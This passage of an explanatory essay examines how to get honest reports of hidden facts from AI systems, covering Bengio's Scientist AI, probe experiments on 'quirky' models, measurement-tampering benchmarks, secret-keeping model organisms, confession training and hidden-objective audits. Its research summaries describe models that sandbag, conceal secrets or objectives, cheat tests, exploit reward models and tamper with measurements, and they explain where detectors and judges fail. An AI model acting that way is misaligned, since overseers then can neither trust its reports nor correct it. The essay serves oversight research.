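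Somebody still has to decide what counts as factual, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it. They would record a published scientific theory as a communication act, which leaves the AI free to doubt it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses a looser rule, and gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. The stricter rule seems better for this purpose, because an AI that learns a theory as a recorded fact can't also weigh the evidence against it. Measurements can also introduce errors. If engineers enter "the water was clear" when they know only that the dashboard read "clear", a stuck sensor puts a falsehood among the facts. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind, and recommend checking the data and having the AI abstain more often where the stakes are high.

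### A probability for every statement

Let y be the statement in question, x the context, and Dₙ the n records in the data. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a starting probability P₀ on all the records:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ covers causal models, which are programs that specify how some things in the world bring about others. It might, for example, give shorter programs a higher probability. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so developers train a network Q to approximate it. They do this by reducing an objective J, which must satisfy two conditions:

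- J(Q) is never negative.
- J(Q) = 0 only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every question the system can take.

Bengio and colleagues state these as requirements and leave the choice of a particular J to whoever builds the system.

The main innovation concerns claims that appear in the data only because somebody made them. Whenever the AI explains why someone wrote X, training forces it to include "X is true" among the latent variables in its explanation. The AI must therefore give X a probability, though it doesn't have to believe X.

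Suppose three doctors independently write that there are parasites in the water. The starting probability of parasites is 0.1, and each doctor would write this with probability 0.7 if there were parasites and 0.1 if there weren't. The probability that all three write it is then:

0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0352

A model without a shared cause would give each letter a probability of 0.16, and all three together 0.16³, or about 0.004. Including the parasites makes the records almost nine times as probable, so training should favour a model that includes them. The posterior probability of parasites is 0.0343/0.0352, or about 0.97. If the second and third doctors had only copied the first, their letters would add no evidence and the posterior would be 0.44. For the same reason, Bengio says, the AI wouldn't conclude that the earth is flat just because many people said so.

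A further component, the explainer, proposes which latent variables to consider. If z stands for the candidate explanations, the AI can work out the probability of y by averaging over them:

P(y | x) = the sum over z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Suppose an AI is asked whether people in the east of the town will fall ill next week. It gives parasites a probability of 0.6 as the explanation, a chemical 0.3 and anything else 0.1. If the chance of illness under these explanations is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.02 respectively, the AI's answer is about 0.42. Overseers can also read the explanations it used.

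Van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection applies more to the explainer than to the target, which is the ideal posterior. That posterior covers every causal model that a program can express, and Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one is correct. The explainer can generate only a few candidates at a time and may miss the correct one.

### How far this is the realist's target

The training target is a reasonable probability given the evidence, which can differ from the truth. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may be mistaken if the data are poor or the starting probabilities (P₀) are bad. When the records can't distinguish between two hypotheses, a preference in P₀ for short programs would decide the answer, and van Fraassen denies that simplicity is a sign of truth. An overseer who agrees with him has no reason to trust the AI's probability in these cases, even if the AI calculated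 it perfectly.

The paper uses "observable" more broadly than van Fraassen does, to include whatever a record might directly register and whatever follows from that. Parasites under a microscope therefore count as observable, but a person's intentions don't. An AI can still be right or wrong about the probability of something unobservable. We may never observe whether a party guest meant to poison the others, but "the posterior probability that she meant to lies between 0.85 and 0.95" is a mathematical claim about P₀ and the data, and enough computation would show whether it is true. Van Fraassen's agnostic could accept that claim as mathematics without adopting P₀ as her own opinion.

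### What the argument assumes

The argument that Scientist AI would be accurate needs several assumptions about the data, meaning and generalization:

- As the data grow, they reveal everything about the world's causal structure that observation could reveal.
- The models that explain the data best usually contain facts about the world as well as facts about who said what.
- With enough data and computation, the AI doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence unless the data warrant it.
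- The causal mechanisms at work in the future are the same as those at work in the past.
- After enough training, Q is close to Pₙ on nearly all the questions that people go on to ask.

Bengio and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that the world usually causes people's beliefs, and that a single fact can explain many reports in different places. They defend the third with what they call semantic anchoring. The word "parasites" appears in measurements, claims, translations, paraphrases and contradictions, and the AI has to account for all of them. A latent variable with a private meaning should fit this evidence worse, or take longer to describe.

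They say builders should test these two assumptions, for example by comparing the AI's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", or by asking the same question in several languages.

The assumptions are plausible for ordinary cases, but the example of the three doctors establishes only that some shared cause improves the fit. "Competent doctors would conclude that there are parasites" could also explain the letters, as well as prescriptions and laboratory orders, and it is a more immediate cause of them than the parasites are. Scientist AI has some protection here because it uses separate sentences for what doctors believe and for "there are parasites". The data also help distinguish the two sentences, since they contain many cases in which people believed something and later found out that they were wrong. But the data contain no such corrections for mistakes that people never discover.

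### Confident answers and "unknown"

Honest reporting also requires that training never reward the AI for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The data are fixed during a training run, and nothing that happens after the AI answers can affect its score. The AI therefore can't improve its score by advising the plant to leave the wall up or to do without a microscope. Developers may add later observations to the data, but only for a new training run.

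An AI that forecasts honestly may still have to account for how its forecast changes the outcome. Suppose it announces that an outbreak has probability q, and people boil more water when q is higher, so the actual chance of an outbreak is 0.6 − 0.4q. The announcement is accurate only if q = 0.6 − 0.4q, which gives about 0.43. Some questions have several such solutions or none, in which case a separate program chooses what to release, using criteria that people can inspect.

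That program also contains a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers specified. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system returns "noprediction". An overseer who sees this learns that the AI predicted a risk in answering, but not whether the statement was true.

For the answers the AI does give, the central requirement is epistemic caution, which means the AI should rarely be confident when the posterior doesn't justify it. Bengio and colleagues define a failure using a number ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.1, the AI fails on a question when it gives a probability above 0.95 and the posterior is below 0.9, or when it gives a probability below 0.05 and the posterior is above 0.1. They prove that the share of questions on which the AI fails shrinks towards zero as training continues.

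The proof is that Q differs from Pₙ by more than ρ/2 on every failure, and the last assumption in the list above is that such differences become rare. The result therefore gives no reason to expect caution that is independent of that assumption. Caution alone also doesn't make an AI useful, since one that answered 0.5 to everything would never fail the test.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes an AI that labels a statement true if its probability is near 1, false if it is near 0, and unknown if it is in between. In the worst case, he says, the AI reports only what people could have deduced and answers "unknown" to everything else. "Unknown" could then mean that the evidence doesn't settle the question, or that the network has worked out the answer without reporting it. Bengio concludes that his approach is sufficient for safety even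 though it doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). People can trust the confident answers, and they can decline to act if the AI can't confirm that the probability of harm is below some threshold.

A cautious AI would be an improvement on the SmartVault's human simulator. If a thief faked the footage perfectly, the AI couldn't report the theft, but it would answer "unknown", and the overseers could send someone to look.

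But the guarantee covers only most questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may be overconfident on rare ones, much as a well-established theory can fail when an experiment tests it under new conditions. The SmartVault's planner searches for plans that look good, so it may find plans that the AI is overconfident about. If the AI were wrongly confident about one plan in a million, a search through ten million plans would turn up about ten such mistakes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case is hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. He would train the planner and the guardrail together, and have the system reject questions on which it estimates its answers are unreliable.

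### When saying nothing is costly

Bengio's claim that this is enough for safety is strongest when an AI proposes an action and people lose little by refusing it. At the water plant, where an outbreak is a loss of 100 and a shutdown a loss of 5, suppose the posterior probability of illness is 0.02, but the AI can confirm only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.2. The cautious choice is to shut down and lose 5, when continuing would have had an expected loss of 2. The extra expected loss of 3 may be acceptable for the sake of caution.

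Now suppose that a shutdown would leave the town's hospital without water. The overseers ask whether continuing the supply would kill anyone and whether shutting it down would, and the AI answers "unknown" to both. A rule against anything the AI can't confirm is safe then forbids both options, although the overseers have to choose one. They need to know which is more dangerous, and the AI may have worked that out without reporting it.

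Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option, and that other cases need a separate analysis. The guardrail wouldn't block a useful warning. If telling people about parasites in their water lowers the probability of a death from 0.03 to 0.01, the warning adds no risk, so the system releases it. But the guardrail can't turn an "unknown" into a warning, and if the AI doesn't mention a danger that is already in the water, people will keep drinking the water.

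### When a word drifts

A change in meaning would be worse, because it would make even the confident answers unreliable. Suppose the variable named "there are parasites in the water" comes to represent, during training, whether a laboratory would report parasites. The two agree whenever the laboratory's test works. If a parasite the test can't detect gets into the water, the AI will confidently answer that there are none. An overseer following Bengio's advice would trust that answer and keep the supply open.

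The result about epistemic caution can't reveal this problem, because it compares Q with the posterior for a sentence and depends on the sentence meaning the same thing in both. When asked at his talk which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio named this problem. He has arguments that meanings shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the AI uses words as an ordinary language model does. Such a test could catch strange meanings, but it might miss a drift towards what people or laboratories would say, because ordinary language models also learn from what people say.

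Bengio and colleagues reply that only a coordinated drift towards some serious harm would be dangerous. They expect such drift to be rare because nothing in training rewards it, and they say a word with a weak anchor should make the AI less certain. This reply is about whether the AI might cause a catastrophe, but a single wrong answer about parasites could still mislead the plant manager. A drift towards human opinion also wouldn't be random, since most of the data record what people said. It would cause errors in every case where people are fooled in the same way, even if the AI had no goal of its own.

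### Other objections

Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that sorting the data takes sides on whether moral claims can be true. They answer that everyone can agree that somebody said "torture is wrong", whatever they think of the claim itself. They don't promise that the AI will find the moral truth if there is one. Another objection is that factual statements are scarce outside mathematics and science, so the AI may not learn how to answer factual questions about, say, people's motives. They intend to give it practice by making it judge the truth of every claim it has to explain.

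LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that a network could contain information that no English statement expresses, and that a hidden process could produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It argues that such a process would have to show up in the explanations or keep up a pattern of errors that training penalises. Its main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with similar scores, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small, but acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice. It also notes that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, so it gives no assurance about any single answer.

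*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also questions whether an AI that can't model itself could still predict the world. This objection is weaker against the 2026 design, because that AI does model its own released answers.

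Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports two further doubts: that the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper, and that it might arrive too late to matter. The doubts are connected because the quicker method loses Bengio's guarantees. Those guarantees require training a model from scratch, which is expensive. LawZero also plans to fine-tune existing models, which would be quicker. But an existing language model has already learned from text that mixes facts with claims, so experiments would be needed to show that its words have the right meanings.

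### Three ways to answer a question about parasites

An AI can do three things with a claim about something unobservable:

| What the AI does | What it tells the overseer | What would make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to judge | "I can't say whether parasites are making people ill." | It could have judged after all |
| Reports an accepted theory | "According to the health authority's theory, parasites are making people ill." | The theory doesn't say that |
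| Asserts the claim with a probability | "Parasites are making people ill (probability 0.3)." | The evidence supports a different probability |

Scientist AI could give any of these answers. Overseers can ask it what somebody would say, and get something like an ordinary language model's answer, or ask it whether the claim is true.

Suppose the health authority accepts a theory that blames parasites, but the AI has readings from the cracked filter that point to a chemical. If the AI labels "Parasites are making people ill" as something the theory implies, the overseer can use the theory to make predictions, as a physicist who is agnostic about electrons uses electron theory. If the AI labels the sentence as a claim about the world with a probability of 0.3, she learns that the theory is probably wrong about the cause.

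With the costs given earlier, a boil notice has an expected cost of 6.6 when the probability of parasites is 0.3, so she should shut the plant down at a cost of 5. If the AI's probability were 0.9, the notice would have an expected cost of 1.8 and she should issue it. The sentence about the theory would be the same in both cases, so she can't use it to choose between them unless she already knows how reliable the authority's theories are. If the claim had no label, she might take it for the AI's own confident judgement and issue the notice when she should have shut the plant down.

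The AI can also give a range of probabilities. A range from 0 to 1 amounts to declining to judge. A range from 0.6 to 0.9 is enough for her to choose the boil notice over a shutdown, because the notice is better at any probability above 0.5. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't settle the choice, because it extends to both sides of 0.5.

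## What experiments show about recovering facts that evaluators cannot see

An overseer who asks whether there are parasites in the water can't grade the answer, because she doesn't know it. Researchers who test methods for getting true answers have the same problem. They usually get round it by choosing facts they know and hiding them from whatever plays the overseer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) explains that if human experts couldn't answer the test questions, nobody could tell whether a method had worked.

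### Alice, Bob and the probe

Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and trained eight models on each, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. In one set, models learned to answer Bob questions as if every city east of Greenwich were in the northern hemisphere and every other city in the southern, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. In another, they learned to accept a sum in Bob questions only if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 14 = 47.

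The researchers then tried to read the right answer from inside the model while it was answering as Bob. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that turn the numbers in one layer of a network into a score. They trained the probes on Alice's questions, where the model's output matches the right answer. A probe for the truth and a probe for what the model is about to say would both fit that training data, just as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the SmartVault's labels. The researchers could tell the two kinds of probe apart by testing them on Bob's questions, where the right answer and the model's output differ.

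In the strictest test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79. The share of the gap it recovered was:

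(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report that the best method recovered 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than the training questions, a figure presumably calculated from unrounded scores. It recovered 89 per cent when the test questions were no harder.

The method's average includes recoveries of 92 per cent of the gap on hemispheres, 49 per cent on subtraction and 40 per cent on science questions. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked what the model was going to output. Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing a layer without using Bob's correct answers, but they did so partly because they had seen which layers worked for Bob. An overseer without those answers would have to trust that the rule carried over to her own case.

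Some of the probes relied on consistency instead of labels. One method looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when it learned from all the questions, as its inventors intended. With one model, varying the wording of the questions cut its result from 67 per cent to roughly zero, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87 to 83. Consistency seems to be a weak guide to truth here, as it was for the reporter that picked a coherent story at random.

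Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that flags unusual internal activity without identifying the right answer. It scored about 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, although they built it without any examples of Bob's. Its practical value depends on how rare untruthful answers are. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is untruthful, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of those and flags 5 per cent of the truthful ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 9 untruthful ones and about 500 truthful ones.

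### Measurements that can mislead

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built cases closer to the SmartVault, in which several measurements all indicate success when the real outcome was failure. Bob's mistakes, by contrast, were not attempts to make anything look good.

| Dataset | What the evaluators see | Hidden fact | Source of the true answer |
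|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three measurements printed by a short program | Whether the simulated vault still holds its diamond | The program's final state |
| Stories | What three audits of a company's bank account would find | Whether an AI in the story really made its profit target | GPT-4's opinion |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has three features | Whether the original text met a certain condition | GPT-4's opinion |
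| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | Whether the program is correct | Reference solutions, many of them by GPT-4 |

Each dataset has a trusted part, with simple cases in which the measurements always agree with the truth, and an untrusted part in which they may not. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted cases and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted cases, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone. A detector must score those cases lower than the ones where the diamond is really there, without labels showing which untrusted cases are which.

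If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably tampered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such inconsistent cases, hoping it would also detect tampering that had fully succeeded. This technique was the best on the stories and beat simple baselines on the text properties, though it performed well below a probe trained on the true answers. It needs examples of partial tampering to learn from, and a fault that corrupted all the measurements together would not produce any.

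On the vault task, four techniques beat the baselines, but the paper describes their performance as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another. On the function correctness task, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The trusted programs in that task had four lines or fewer, and the detector had to judge longer ones. A wrong program can easily pass every test. For example, if a program should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, it still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

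This is discouraging, because Roger and colleagues consider function correctness the dataset closest to a problem that developers will soon face. They couldn't tell whether the techniques were at fault or the dataset was unrepresentative. The models were also poor at predicting which tests a program would pass, so they may not have contained the information the probes were meant to detect.

Roger and colleagues did not use the true answers in training, but they did use them to choose which techniques to feature in the main part of the paper. A real overseer would not have those answers when choosing a technique. The cases were also fixed in advance, so no AI was under pressure to get past the detectors.

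*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that even correct evaluations throughout training cannot guarantee an honest agent if the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent agree on the variables in the world and on which words refer to them, so solving the problem of translation would not remove the difficulty. But the theorem doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong, so it is compatible with Mallen and colleagues' finding that probes trained on easy, honest cases usually carry over.

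### Models with planted secrets

These models were small, and Bob's wrong answers made no effort to hide anything. By 2025, researchers were training models to use a fact while denying that they had it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never uses it.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt and refuses to reveal what the instruction is.
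- One gives advice suited to a user of a particular sex, and denies knowing the user's sex when asked.

A smaller language model served as the overseer. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus the output of a tool, and had to guess the secret. The experimenters told it what kind of secret to look for. They had planted each secret, so they knew the answer in every case.

The most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor began the model's reply with words announcing the secret and let the model finish the sentence. In another, the auditor had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. On direct questions about the secret, these methods succeeded over 90 per cent of the time with the encoded instructions and with the user's sex, which random guessing would get right half the time. Every tool was largely ineffective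 on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think training had suppressed that English word, and results improved when they asked for it in another language.

Tools that read the model's internals also helped, but less, because a model can refuse a question without using the secret. During many refusals, the model's current computation may therefore contain nothing about it. The secret is still stored somewhere in the network, but anyone trying to translate the network's hidden knowledge will miss it if their tool reads only that computation.

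The way experimenters train a secret into a model can also affect which tools seem to work. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without mixing in ordinary conversations. As a result, the secret-word model's internal activity was always biased towards its secret, which made the tools that read this activity look unrealistically good. That advantage disappeared after the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples.

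Later work has tried to make the test harder. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault) that withholds what it can work out about vulnerabilities in computer code. It resists all the elicitation methods that the researchers tried, yet its written reasoning contains evidence of the solution it withholds. This evidence matters because a model that had lost the ability would also give no answer, and no method could recover anything from it. The paper does not claim that the model would resist every method.

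Another approach is to use secrets that researchers did not plant for the experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored language models. This makes the test less artificial, but researchers must still know the censored facts from another source to score the answers.

### Training a model to confess

An AI can often report what it has done more easily than anyone else can find out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. This lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting to cheating earns a reward for the confession and does not lower the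 reward for the main answer.

This judge doesn't have the true answers either. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect honesty anyway. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a dishonest one has 50 per cent. Training will favour cheating. But a model that has cheated can usually show exactly how, and the judge only has to check that claim. If the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time and a false denial half the time, the model does better by confessing.

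In one experiment that supports this, researchers trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words, on tasks that required sentences of set lengths. The model's main answers got better at convincing the judge and worse at meeting the length requirement. Its confessions, with the same weak judge, became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all the failures. A stronger evaluator supplied the true scores.

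OpenAI reports that cases in which the model failed to comply and then didn't confess averaged 4.4 per cent across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. As defined, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 40 per cent of cases, for example, it would have left 11 per cent of its misbehaviour unconfessed. OpenAI says nearly all the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

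The argument for honesty depends on the judge having a fair chance of catching a false denial. Suppose the judge would find some subtle tampering unaided only 1 per cent of the time, and would misunderstand a true but technical explanation of it 10 per cent of the time. Leaving the tampering out of a report would then succeed 99 per cent of the time and admitting it 90 per cent, so training would favour leaving it out. Developers could raise the reward for serious admissions or give the judge more computing power, and both would widen the range of cases in which training favours honesty. But neither would help when the judge couldn't understand the tampering at all, which is where the human simulator was most dangerous.

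In a follow-up run, training improved confessions on most tests, but they seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases. A developer would need to know why the model had given wrong answers before trusting its other test scores.

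They also warn that a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal those problems. In related work, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within a model to report directly on the model's internal states.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to get beyond the judge's limits. During training, the model learns to answer under evaluators of varying quality, with information about how good each one is. In use, people ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping it will extrapolate from the pattern and report the facts it has learned. But the training contains no answers graded by an ideal evaluator, so a direct translator and an unusually careful human simulator might both continue the pattern.

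### A constructive empiricist's theory of a neural network

Overseers might choose not to seek hidden facts about an AI's workings at all. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply van Fraassen's philosophy to explaining a neural network. They keep a growing record of the network's inputs and outputs, and maintain a simpler model, called a surrogate, that people can read. The surrogate must agree with the network on every recorded case, and when a new case conflicts with it, it must be repaired by a documented procedure. They do not claim that the network really uses the surrogate's rules to reach its answers.

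The demonstration uses a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. The surrogate consists of boxes. A box might cover animals whose diameter, height and shell weight each lie within a certain range, and assign them to the oldest class. If a new animal falls outside every box, the procedure tries to stretch a box of the right class to include it. If no box can stretch without contradiction, the procedure gives the animal its own box. If two animals look identical on the chosen measurements but the network classified them differently, the procedure allows one more measurement per box and rebuilds all the boxes.

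This lets auditors check the surrogate against the record, trace each rule to the cases behind it, and avoid incompatible explanations from different tools. It also prevents the common overclaim of presenting a readable approximation as the network's actual reasoning.

The standard is weaker than van Fraassen's, though. Müller and colleagues require a surrogate to agree with all available observations and promise to repair it if needed, but they don't guarantee that it will agree with the rest. A surrogate with a separate box for every animal would match the whole record but give an auditor no information about the next animal. Müller and colleagues value compact rules, which discourages such a surrogate, but like van Fraassen, they treat compactness as a practical virtue.

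The surrogate also has to copy the network's mistakes. The abalone network was right only 64 per cent of the time, so a perfect surrogate would misclassify many animals in the same way. An auditor of the network wants this, but a buyer who wants to know an abalone's age would need another source.

What produces the answers matters little for the abalone network, but it could matter a great deal for a capable assistant. An honest assistant and a scheming one may have given the same answers so far, in which case the same surrogate would fit both. Müller and colleagues allow the record to include extra measurements, such as estimates of which inputs influenced each answer, and these might distinguish the two assistants. But the framework would still provide no account of either assistant's aims.

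### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated, and *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three found it. The team that failed could only question the model, without access to its internals or training data.

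A surrogate that perfectly matched the model's recorded answers would not by itself have revealed the objective, so the result supports examining more than behaviour. It is less clear how much access to the model's internals helped. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained clues about the objective, and with only four teams, skill or luck could explain part of the difference. Cywiński and colleagues' auditors did better by questioning the model than by reading its internals. *AuditBench*, however, mentions a 2025 study in which auditors who could only question models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

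*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) helps to explain why the results differ. The researchers planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an AI agent try to identify each bias. They also measured how often each model's written reasoning openly relied on the bias when it gave a biased answer. The more often it did, the more often agents without access to the model's internals succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor who can read about the bias in the reasoning may have little need for the internals. Auditing is harder when a bias changes the answers but does not appear in the reasoning, so a benchmark made up mostly of models whose reasoning reveals their biases will make auditing look easier than it is.

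How a model got a result can matter as much as the objective behind it. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

A record of only passes and fails would support the larger figure, and a surrogate could fit that record perfectly. But the record would badly mislead a company deciding whether to give the model three days of unsupervised work. Van Fraassen's standard would require the record to include how the model passed as well as whether it did, because people can observe what a model does during a test, such as which files it changes.

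### Facts that nobody could have scored

Scoring each of these experiments required an answer from a person or a stronger model, so the experiments sample only from facts that people can find out. Mallen and colleagues' "hard" questions were hard for small models or involved less familiar cities and larger numbers. An undiscovered fault in a chip would be hard in a different way, because nobody yet knows about it. A method that works on the hardest quarter of known questions might also work on questions nobody can yet answer, but the 75 per cent figure doesn't measure how well it would do there.

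Researchers could partly close this gap by asking questions whose answers people will only learn later. A reporter could predict in which districts people will fall ill next week, or what a laboratory test still under development will find, and the researchers could score the prediction afterwards. This would still leave out facts that never show up in any observation.

Most of the hidden facts about the world were also either facts that van Fraassen's standard already covers or simple matters of arithmetic and programming. Anyone could look up a city or check what a simulated vault contains. We therefore learn most from the experiments about the gap between the record and the truth about observables, and much less about a case like the water plant's, where a parasite and a chemical might each fit everything people ever see. In that case a probe might have nothing to find, because a network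 can predict well without representing the underlying cause, as the orbit study showed. If the probe returned no clear answer, an overseer couldn't tell whether it had failed or the network had never represented the difference.

All the tests used concepts that people and models share, such as "true", "female" or "the diamond is in the vault", so none required researchers to find something familiar in a model that divides up the world in an unfamiliar way. Experiments with planted secrets also don't show how a model would store something it had come to conceal over a long and varied training. Cywiński and colleagues expect such a secret might be spread more widely through the network and harder to extract.

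Developers with a good detector would also be tempted to train against it by rewarding a model whenever the detector found nothing wrong. The theory of partial observation suggests that such training could make outcomes look better without improving them. Roger and colleagues did not test this and left it for future work. Until someone tests it, a detector's score on models that were not trained against it is a poor guide to how it would perform as part of the reward.
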